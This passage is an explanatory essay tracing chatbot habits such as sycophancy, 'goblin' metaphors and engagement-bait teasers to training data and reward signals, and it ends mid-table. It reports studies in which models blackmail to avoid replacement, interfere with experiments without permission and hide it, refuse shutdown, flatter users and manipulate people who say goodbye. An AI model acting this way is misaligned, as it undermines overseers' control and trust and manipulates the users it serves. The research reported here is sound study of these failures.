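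Newer scenarios suggest that the improvement is real but limited. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in charge of an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. Claude Opus 4.6, which never blackmails in the older test, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates are not estimates of ordinary behaviour either.

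### A script or a plan?

Critics objected early on that the blackmail scenario had steered the models. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line in the instructions about the AI's ability to continue pursuing its goals. One commenter found the line's hint obvious.

The objection that the scenario reads like fiction weakens the forecast of Claude's behavior more than the explanation for it. If it does read like fiction, it is a poor guide to what Claude would do in a real office, where emails are mostly dull. But Kutasov and colleagues describe a model that responds to fictional cues with a fictional ending, which is consistent with the objection.

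The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real. This seems to count against the fiction account, since a model knowingly playing a part should presumably be bolder when nothing seems to be at stake. However, characters in a thriller also believe that their situation is real, so a model continuing a thriller might write that the situation is real.

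LawAI, a research institute, offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on stories. It argues that the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates for a system with goals best explain the behaviour. It cites the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which weighed the risk of acting unethically against an "existential threat" and settled on using Johnson's private life as leverage. In Schank's terms, this account describes planning rather than following a script, because an AI with a goal, an imminent shutdown and a compromising email could work out blackmail for itself.

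Changing the AI's name changed its behaviour even though those incentives stayed the same, so incentives can't be the only influence. But safety training may have attached better values to the name Claude, and a planner with better values would also behave better. Testing a capable model pretrained without stories about dangerous AI would separate the two explanations. If it blackmailed Johnson just as often, the stories would not be necessary for the blackmail. The closest existing model is the filtered one that Tice and colleagues trained, but it is too small to be tested in this scenario.

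### Who is to blame for the story

Anthropic was careful to say only that "we believe the original source of the behaviour was internet text" portraying AI as evil, as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Kutasov and colleagues likewise write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. They did not test this by removing the science fiction, or use influence functions to estimate which documents had mattered. Their remedies worked, but that doesn't show that science fiction caused the problem, since good stories can improve a model's behaviour whatever the cause.

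Headlines were firmer than Anthropic's stated belief about the training data. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) presented that belief as an accusation. The Next Web concluded that Claude had blackmailed Johnson "because we wrote the script".

That "we" is too broad, because the novelists and people arguing on forums who wrote the stories did not choose them as training text or decide how much safety training an email-reading agent should have. Even if Anthropic's explanation is entirely right, the stories explain only where the behaviour came from. It was still there in the finished product because of a gap in safety training, which was Anthropic's responsibility. The experiments also suggest that developers have little need for authors to write about nicer robots, because adding a modest amount of good text did more than removing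 bad text.

### Sales, service and scams

None of these experiments measured the effect of sales, service or scam text on its own. Tice and colleagues varied what their models read about AI. Minder and colleagues added reflections to harmful documents and to a random sample of harmless ones. The harmful documents may well include some scams, and the harmless ones must include some advertising, but the paper does not report results for either separately. So the fourth check has not yet been done for the scripts that ordinary users are most likely to meet.

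The results from stories about dangerous AI may not apply to sales copy, which usually has no AI in it. If a model learns about the Assistant mostly from text about AIs, sales copy should influence it less. However, *Story Imprinting* found that the Assistant picked up habits from human characters about as readily as from AI characters.

Sales text would also be harder to remove. A search for terms such as "Skynet" and "large language model" finds most documents about AI, but sales pitches also appear in documents about other subjects. Deleting every sales letter from the training text would still leave thousands of these pitches. For example, one text that the filter caught was a podcast interview about the likelihood of war between humans and another intelligent species. Halfway through, the host recommended a free course on networking, assured listeners that it was "not gross or salesy",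 and gave the web address twice.

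## Tracing a behaviour back to training documents

*Data attribution* estimates which training documents made a given piece of a model's writing more likely. It can estimate a genre's effect with less compute than retraining a model without that genre.

### How an influence function works

Statisticians devised the best-known method, the *influence function*, in the 1970s. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model ends its answers on teasers. Let f be a score for that behaviour, such as the log-probability of a teaser, and let z be one training document. The influence of z is the rate at which f would rise if z counted for slightly more in training. Four steps lead to a formula that needs no retraining:

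1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, which is the penalty for bad predictions. At the lowest point, the loss has no slope in any direction.
2. Now let z count for a little more, by an amount ε. This adds a slope of ε∇L(z), where the gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z rises as each weight increases.
3. The weights shift until the slope is zero again. A shift of Δ changes the slope by H × Δ, where H is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. To cancel the added slope, Δ must equal −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z).
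4. If ∇f lists how fast f rises with each weight, the shift changes f by ∇f · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Suppose a model has only two weights and ∇f = (2, 1), so raising either weight makes teasers more likely. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, multiplying a document's gradient by H⁻¹ divides its first number by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

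| Document | ∇L | H⁻¹ ∇L | Influence on teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales page | (−2, −1) | (−0.5, −1) | 2 |
| Recipe | (1, −1) | (0.25, −1) | 0.5 |

Training moves weights against the gradient, so the sales page raises both weights. The recipe lowers the first and raises the second. The first weight has high curvature, which means the rest of the training text keeps it from moving far. The recipe therefore lowers it only slightly, and the recipe's total influence is positive. Without H⁻¹, the recipe would score −1 and appear to discourage teasers.

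H is the main difficulty with real models. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. It may not even have an inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point and many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats a network's layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact table would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables have about a million each.

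Even a perfect calculation would only describe small changes near the finished weights, so it could not show how a model trained without any sales copy would have turned out.

### The texts behind a refusal to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues used the method on models with up to 52 billion parameters, and their study remains the best-known attempt to trace an assistant's behaviour to pretraining text. In one test, a user asked an assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed "living and learning".

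For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts included a passage about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about an Israeli coalition government. They shared little with the reply except words such as "existing". For the largest model, the top text was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and asks its departing crew why they can't stay. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse identified the scene as an excerpt from the sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and pointed out that Hal isn't trying to prevent a shutdown there. Another influential text described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. A separate search, limited to documents that shared keywords with the exchange, found a piece in which the organs of a chronically ill person argue with one another.

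Only one of these three texts has an AI in it. Stories about machines may well have contributed to the reply, but so did writing about people struggling to stay alive. A filter for science fiction would have kept the texts about the desert and the illness.

The larger model's pattern does not depend much on wording. In a test described in Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), researchers translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish. The same English texts still influenced the translated reply, more strongly in larger models.

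No single text mattered much, though. None of the eight replies that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a text with an influence as high as 1, which would make a reply about 2.7 times as likely. Values above 0.1, which would make a reply about 11% more likely, were rare. The top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the reply, but the researchers scanned millions of texts, so even 1% is a large number.

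They also found that a text had almost no influence unless the part resembling the prompt came before the part resembling the reply. This is encouraging for anyone studying scripts, because a letter that apologises and then makes an offer should count as evidence for that order only.

### Why matching words do not show cause

A much simpler approach is to search the training text for the model's own words. This requires a model whose developer has published all of its training data, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, midtraining and post-training in about four and a half seconds per reply. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool finds the longest passages in the reply that also occur in the training text, keeps those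 made of the least common words, and shows up to ten documents for each. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the reply. The hobbit line is short and ordinary, and a model could easily have put it together without that piece of fan fiction. A stock phrase such as "sorry for the inconvenience" presumably occurs in a huge number of documents, so ten picked at random are little help in working out where the model learned to use it.

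The matching words may also be outside the part of the response that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgments by OLMo 2. About 86% of the matching words were in the model's preliminary reasoning, 12% were in its explanation, and only about 1% were in the decision itself, which was the behaviour to be explained.

Exact matching also misses sources that differ in detail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, exact matching scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Sales letters that follow the same script vary in the same way, because each writer fills in a different product, price and deadline. Exact matching can show that a fixed phrase was in the training text,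 which helps with the first check on where a habit came from, but it is poorly suited to finding a sequence of moves.

### The 2026 studies of post-training data

Most recent attribution research traces post-training data, partly because the datasets are small enough for researchers to remove the suspected documents and train again.

An ordinary influence function starts from particular replies, so it also picks up whatever those replies happen to mention. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) describes a model, fine-tuned on misaligned opinions, that recommended violent revenge in a reply also mentioning identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The usual method pointed to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers replaced f with the strength of a persona vector for "evil", the scores pointed instead to historical oppression, conspiracy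 theories and crime.

The quickest shortcut skips the gradients and projects each training example onto the vector. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for an influence function. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations in a public collection written by volunteers raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on just the 5% of conversations with the safest shortcut scores gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

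The shortcut sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples did not look evil, as with faulty solutions to maths problems. A similar filter for salesiness could miss training examples that make a model salesy but do not read like a sales pitch.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a fault that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but complied with them after preference training if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers compared the model's activations when it complied and when it refused, then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected replies differed in a similar way. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining cut the harmful replies by 63%. Swapping their labels instead, so that training favoured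 the originally rejected reply, cut them by 78%. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, September 2026) showed that examples of the same kind of harm can differ greatly in their effects. Fine-tuning a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that share. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A safety classifier was a poor guide to influence, since removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

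Paulo and colleagues also found that the examples that matter most differ between models. Scores from one model were somewhat useful for another, but worked best on the model that had produced them. This is a problem for outsiders, who can't compute gradients for ChatGPT and would have to assume that an open model had learned its habits from the same documents.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

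In reinforcement learning, tracing a habit means finding which of the model's own replies taught it. Nautiyal tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) with a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. The training gave a small model a bonus for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal knew which replies had earned the bonus and could check whether attribution methods found them.

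The methods picked out the right replies more than four times as often as chance would, but ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to "QZXBT", did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. This ranking matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. The methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning anything at all. When Nautiyal compared individual replies and controlled for their fluency, the results varied between runs and between two sets of replies from the same model.

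In all three runs, the gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone, taken where the word occurred in real replies, pointed in a consistent direction. In the gradient of a whole reply, the other words obscured this signal. A researcher tracing teasers should therefore probably look at the gradient of the closing sentence. Real habits are likely to be harder to trace than this one, which Nautiyal had concentrated in a short stretch of training so that there would be a signal to find.

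### Why genre scripts are a hard case

Goodfire's method worked because a fairly small part of the data was responsible for the behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to use it on a model's tendency to agree with users. The researchers removed 60,000 training examples, twice as many as Goodfire had removed, but the model agreed with users just as much as before.

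Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found a similar result with the phrase "Your feelings are valid". They fine-tuned a midtrained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, of which fewer than 0.2% used such wording. They then ranked the examples in several ways, removed the top 10% and trained again. Whichever ranking they used, the model validated people's feelings as often as before.

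Their methods did work in some cases. When they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, a language model acting as judge found nearly all the bad advice. Removing what it flagged cut misaligned answers from 19% to zero. Filtering also affected refusals of harmful requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples changed a model's tendency to open with "I can't".

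Rosser and Lee suspect that midtraining gives the model an assistant-like character with many habits, and that almost any fine-tuning brings these habits out together. Training on only programming problems made the model validate feelings, though less than the full dataset did, and filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a model without midtraining. But the explanation fits this habit imperfectly, because the midtrained model seldom produced the phrase even when given the start of a reply that went on to use it. The experiments used a small sample of the data and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so a full training run might give different results.

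The influence behind a sales script from pretraining would probably be spread across even more documents. Suppose three million sales pages together make a teaser 20 times as likely, which means raising its log-probability by about 3. If the pages contribute equally, each adds one millionth. A researcher who found and removed 10,000 of them would make teasers only about 1% rarer, which would be hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

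The formula may also understate what a familiar genre contributes. A model trained on millions of sales letters predicts the next one well, so the gradient for any one letter is small. Removing that letter changes little because the model learns the same thing from the others, but removing all of them could change a lot.

### Attributing a habit to groups of documents

For these reasons, it makes more sense to measure the influence of a whole genre. Under the influence formula, a group's influence is roughly the sum of its members' influences, so ten copies of the sales page in the example would score 20. But the formula assumes a small change, and removing an entire genre is a large one, so researchers still need to check the sum by retraining the model without the genre.

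Two of the post-training studies removed training data in groups. Twenty language models had written the replies in OLMo 2's preference data, and Goodfire removed everything written by the four that its method found most responsible for harmful replies. Harmful replies fell by 84%, more than when the highest-ranked individual pairs were removed. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to group training examples by concept, then removed whole groups. In their study too, scores based on the persona vector worked better than ordinary influence functions.

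Choosing the groups would be the hard part for genre scripts. Collections of web text are often sorted by topic, which doesn't separate sales pitches from other writing. It would be better to split documents into passages and have a classifier label each one by its rhetorical moves. One group might contain passages that answer a question and stop, while another might contain passages that answer it and then hold something back. If the second group had a much higher total influence on teasers, a researcher could carry out the fourth check by retraining small models without that group, which a university might be able to afford.

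### Flattery, apologies and sales talk

No published study appears to trace service apologies or sales talk to particular pretraining documents. Flattery has had more attention, and many researchers have blamed it on preference training, because people tend to favour replies that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. The table gives the range across the three families.

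| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Flattering or overly gentle personal advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data against a direction for sycophancy in each model's activations. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning.

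This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of flattery in these models. It is weaker evidence for pretraining, because a base model can get a high score for other reasons. The opinion test offers two choices, so random guessing would score 50%. A base model may also agree with a user because text that begins with someone's political views usually continues in agreement with them. And it may drop a correct answer because its confidence in that answer was low from the start. The gentle advice seems more likely to come from supervised fine-tuning.

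Preference data may still matter in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human ratings and finds that people preferred slightly more validating replies on average. The differences were often largest when agreeing was the right thing to do.

The closest evidence on sales copy in pretraining comes from research on misalignment. Vetter and colleagues took the features that made their models misaligned and searched a million web pages for text that activated them. The pages came from a public collection because the models' pretraining data is secret. Most of the top pages concerned villains, domination or mockery. A few pages of adult content also activated the features, and did so intensely, partly because of the urgent calls to action in adult advertising. This links one kind of advertising to features for misalignment, but it doesn't show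 that the models learned those features from adverts or that the features have anything to do with selling.

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the pages they had found. The human-written text did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after the researchers tidied it and paired each page with a suitable question. When another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, misalignment in the largest model reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. The content mattered, but only after a model had rewritten it as an assistant's replies. If sales copy works the same way, a few salesy replies in post-training could do more to make an assistant pushy than many advertisements.

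## How reward training spreads a habit, from creature metaphors to sales teasers

An assistant can become pushy by learning from salesy replies in its post-training data. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without such examples if the model already writes salesy replies occasionally. How common the habit becomes depends on how often the model wrote such replies before this training and how much higher they score than its other replies.

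### How much a reward can do

A model that learns only to score well can drift into strange text that happens to please the scorer. To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then looks for the highest value of

average reward − β × D

where D measures how far the model has moved. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes reply y, and π(y) the probability after training. D is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's replies, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number β sets the cost of moving.

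At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. This happens when r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every reply, where r(y) is the reward for y. Rearranging that condition gives the ideal *policy*, the usual term for a model's probabilities over replies:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each new probability is the old one multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), then rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

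Suppose replies that end on a teaser score 0.3 higher than other replies, and β is 0.1. Since exp(0.3/0.1) is about 20, training multiplies the odds of a teaser by 20. If 1% of replies ended on a teaser before training, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a rate of about 17%. If 0.01% did, the rate rises to only 0.2%.

| Rate before training | Reward advantage 0.1 | Reward advantage 0.3 | Reward advantage 0.6 |
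|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 3.9% |

Under reward training, a habit with no reward advantage stays at its old rate, and a reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however well it would have scored. Pretraining text can therefore matter a great deal even when the visible increase comes from reward, because it may determine whether a habit starts at 1% or at 0.01%.

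A rare habit can still become common if the developer trains in rounds, starting each from the previous round's finished model. With an advantage of 0.3 in each round, a habit at 0.01% rises to 0.2%, then 3.9%, then 45%. The formula is better for comparing habits than for forecasting how common one will become, because developers stop before reaching the ideal policy and some use little or no penalty.

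### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

The clearest public account of a reward spreading a habit is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first looked into it in November 2025, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked to add the word to the list of verbal tics to check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but that didn't seem alarming at the time.

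Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again, this time comparing groups of users. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities. One, called Nerdy, was instructed to be a playful mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

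The instructions partly explained this, but they didn't mention goblins. OpenAI suspected its training, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

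That didn't explain the goblins in conversations where nobody had chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The reward applied only to Nerdy replies, but it affected the others too. This is roughly what one would expect if training had changed something that both kinds of reply depend on, since the same boost multiplies two small rates by about the same factor.

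Fine-tuning then made the habit harder to get rid of. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the favoured replies contain a creature, and the model writes more creatures as a result. Some of the model's replies then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more comfortable with the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

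OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing the model in Codex to mention goblins less, and published a command for users who wanted them back.

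### Why the internet was the wrong first suspect

Pretraining must have supplied the word "goblin", and probably also a link between goblins and nerdy talk. Players of fantasy games often write about goblins, and engineers have blamed gremlins for faults since the Second World War. Someone who found many such examples online could have concluded that the model was just imitating the internet.

OpenAI rejected that explanation because a broad internet trend should have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The same web text was behind every personality's replies, so it couldn't explain why two thirds of the goblin mentions came from the Nerdy one. The explanation would also have suggested the wrong fix, since removing fantasy fiction from the pretraining text would have been expensive and left the reward in place.

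The diagnosis is convincing because each comparison could have contradicted it. Goblins might have been equally common in every personality, or the reward might not have depended on whether a reply mentioned them. Comparing replies to the same task is especially useful because it keeps tasks that naturally involve goblins from distorting the result. It is also much more direct than the attempts to trace a nonsense word through the gradients of a training run.

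The evidence still has gaps. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness and increased the goblins as a side effect. OpenAI reports how many datasets showed the preference but not how strong it was. It also doesn't describe training two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. The drop in goblins after March came from retiring the personality, which also removed the instructions. GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit could survive without those instructions, but the effect of the fine-tuning data can't be separated from that of everything else that changed between models.

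OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" can be charming. The phrase becomes a problem when it recurs across many replies, so a scorer that rates one reply at a time has little chance of catching it.

Loops like this can also run through the public web. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how one model can pass its behaviour to a later one through synthetic training data or ordinary pretraining text, without anyone choosing it. A habit that began with a reward could then appear in a base model and look as if it came from human writing.

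### The thumbs-up and GPT-4o's flattery

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update because of a more serious habit. It finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

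In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

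The formula shows how that can happen even if nobody rewards flattery on purpose. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.3 higher on user feedback. If the main signal has a weight of 90% and feedback 10%, flattery scores 0.15 lower overall. With β at 0.1, a flattery rate of 10% then falls to about 2.4%. With equal weights, the same scores put flattery 0.05 ahead, and the rate rises from 10% to about 15%.

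These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the problem. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to make flattery worse in some cases.

The tests before launch had looked good. The few users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, as would be expected if the fault was a tendency to please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

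Unlike goblins, flattery was never rare. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested already tended to side with the user. A habit that starts at such a high rate needs only a slight reward to become very common. It may also be hard to remove for good. More than a year later, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users thought the flattery was as bad as ever, though the reviewer's own five tests suggested otherwise.

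### "One very specific mistake"

The teasers of March 2026 came with no such explanation. The offer to list famous heart patients was a mild case. MediaCat UK collected stronger ones from a Reddit discussion that began on 7 March. ChatGPT told a user who asked about wolf cuts, a shaggy 1970s-inspired haircut, that stylists make "one very specific mistake" with them that could ruin the result, "especially for your hair type", and added emojis of eyes and scissors. Another reply asked whether the user wanted ChatGPT to "reveal the one life changing hack you might have missed", which would take three minutes.

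Some users complained that the promised information never arrived or didn't exist. A model can write "one very specific mistake" without having a mistake in mind, because such phrases often end this kind of text. It then has to come up with one if a user asks, like the chatbot that played twenty questions without settling on an object.

The endings fit the sales funnel quite well. The full answer works as a free sample. The unnamed mistake gets attention, and the reference to the user's own hair adds interest. The risk of a ruined haircut gives the user a reason to want the answer, and the closing question calls for action. The endings also use some of the other moves in Cheung's sales letters. One promised a foolproof method "that all the fashion photographers use", which relies on the photographers' credentials.

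An assistant's teaser sells nothing, and the user only has to send another message to get the answer. It resembles clickbait at least as closely as sales copy, since clickbait headlines also hold back one fact to get a click, and "You'll never believe…" is more typical of headlines than of sales pitches. The two genres share so many techniques that a two-sentence ending isn't enough to tell which one a model has drawn on.

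On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses". Its examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". OpenAI gave no cause in the note and does not appear to have published one since. It had not replied to MediaCat UK's request for comment. The day after the update, a TechRadar writer could already see the difference. Teasers are not mentioned again in OpenAI's release notes up to 18 August 2026.

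### Text, raters, engagement or instructions

Sales copy and clickbait can explain the teasers' wording, but not why they became so common in one fortnight. The pretraining text behind ChatGPT's models did not change in early March and change back on the 16th, so something else must have made the teasers frequent. There are three main possible causes.

People who rate replies may have preferred the ones with teasers. Reward training would then have made teasers more common, as it did with flattery. OpenAI's 3 March note on GPT-5.3 Instant contains a hint of this. It says the new model "reduces unnecessary dead ends" and directly reflects user feedback. OpenAI may have meant only needless refusals, but a scorer that marks down dead ends could easily come to favour replies that end by opening another topic.

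Researchers can measure whether people prefer such endings. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) shows people a user's message with three possible replies: a direct answer, one with an ordinary follow-up question, and one with a question meant to arouse curiosity. It asks which reply they prefer and, separately, which would make them more likely to continue. It also asks whether the curious question is annoying or invasive. It makes sense to measure these separately because a person can follow up on a teaser without being glad it was there.

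The second candidate is a reward based on engagement, meaning how long people stay or how often they return. MediaCat UK suggests a commercial motive. OpenAI was not yet profitable, and 80% of ChatGPT's users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, so keeping them longer would have made the service more attractive to advertisers. However, when ChatGPT began reminding people to take breaks, 9to5Mac (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that it measures success by return visits, not session length. That doesn't rule out such a reward, since a good cliffhanger can bring people back as well as keep them in a session. But a commercial motive is weak evidence about what OpenAI's reward signals contained.

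The third candidate is an instruction in ChatGPT's *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, which users don't see. A blogger who was about to join the safety organisation Apollo Research tested this in *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. He asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. He left out the system prompt and got no teasers in 450 runs. He then tried more varied questions on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 864 runs in total. A judge model flagged three replies as bait, but he read them and disagreed with all three judgements.

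He also noticed that several ChatGPT models seemed to have acquired the habit at the same time. The yard question still produced a teaser on the website on 16 March but no longer did on the 17th. Retraining several models at once would be slow, whereas changing a shared instruction is quick. OpenAI has used instructions to change its models' behavior before. It changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality through the system prompt in January 2026, and its first response to GPT-4o's flattery was to edit the prompt.

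This is the best evidence available on the teasers, and it makes an instruction the most likely trigger, but it is not conclusive. The blogger could date the start of the problem only roughly, from users' posts on social media. OpenAI's note mentions only GPT-5.3 Instant and, unlike the January note, doesn't refer to a system prompt. Finding no teasers in 450 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, and an instruction could make such a rare tendency common enough for users to notice every day.

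The blogger allows for this. He thinks reinforcement learning may have left the models with some hidden property that made teasers easy to set off. His own figures give a reason to take that seriously. He counted plain offers of further help separately from bait, and those were common even without a system prompt:

| Model | Replies with an unrequested offer of further help |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.6% |
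| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 19.0% |
| Claude models | 16–18% |
| Gemini models | 6–7% |

OpenAI's own definition of teaser-style phrasing includes "If you want…", a common opening for such offers. One of these offers appears in its showcase for GPT-5.3 Instant, where a user asks for help with the path of a long-distance arrow. OpenAI presents the older model's reply, which ends by asking what the calculation is for, as too cautious. The new model's reply, shown on another version of OpenAI's launch page, gives the answer and then adds "If you want a really long-distance scenario", with the promise of a "much more interesting and realistic calculation". Evidently nobody at OpenAI considered this ending a fault at the time.

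Post-training therefore probably taught the models to offer more help, to different degrees at different companies. An instruction then seems to have turned many of these offers into teasers, in wording the models had learned from sales copy and clickbait. If that instruction asked only for a relevant next step, it prompted the offers but not their style. TechRadar's reporter found that a custom instruction against follow-up suggestions made them less frequent but did not stop them, which would make sense if they came partly from training.

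An outside researcher could test part of this by telling a base model and the assistant made from it to end each answer by suggesting a next step, then counting how many suggestions hold something back. If the base model writes as many of these teasers as the assistant, the style comes from pretraining and post-training has added little. If the assistant writes far more, some example or reward has probably favoured them. OpenAI doesn't release the base models behind ChatGPT, so the researcher would have to use an open model and hope that it behaves like ChatGPT.

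### What happens when people say goodbye

A reward for engagement would strongly favour ChatGPT's teasers if they keep users talking, whatever first caused them. The best evidence that they do comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave.

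The researchers first had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others that the chatbot would suffer, and others that the user would miss something. A few described holding the user back by force.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
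|---|---|
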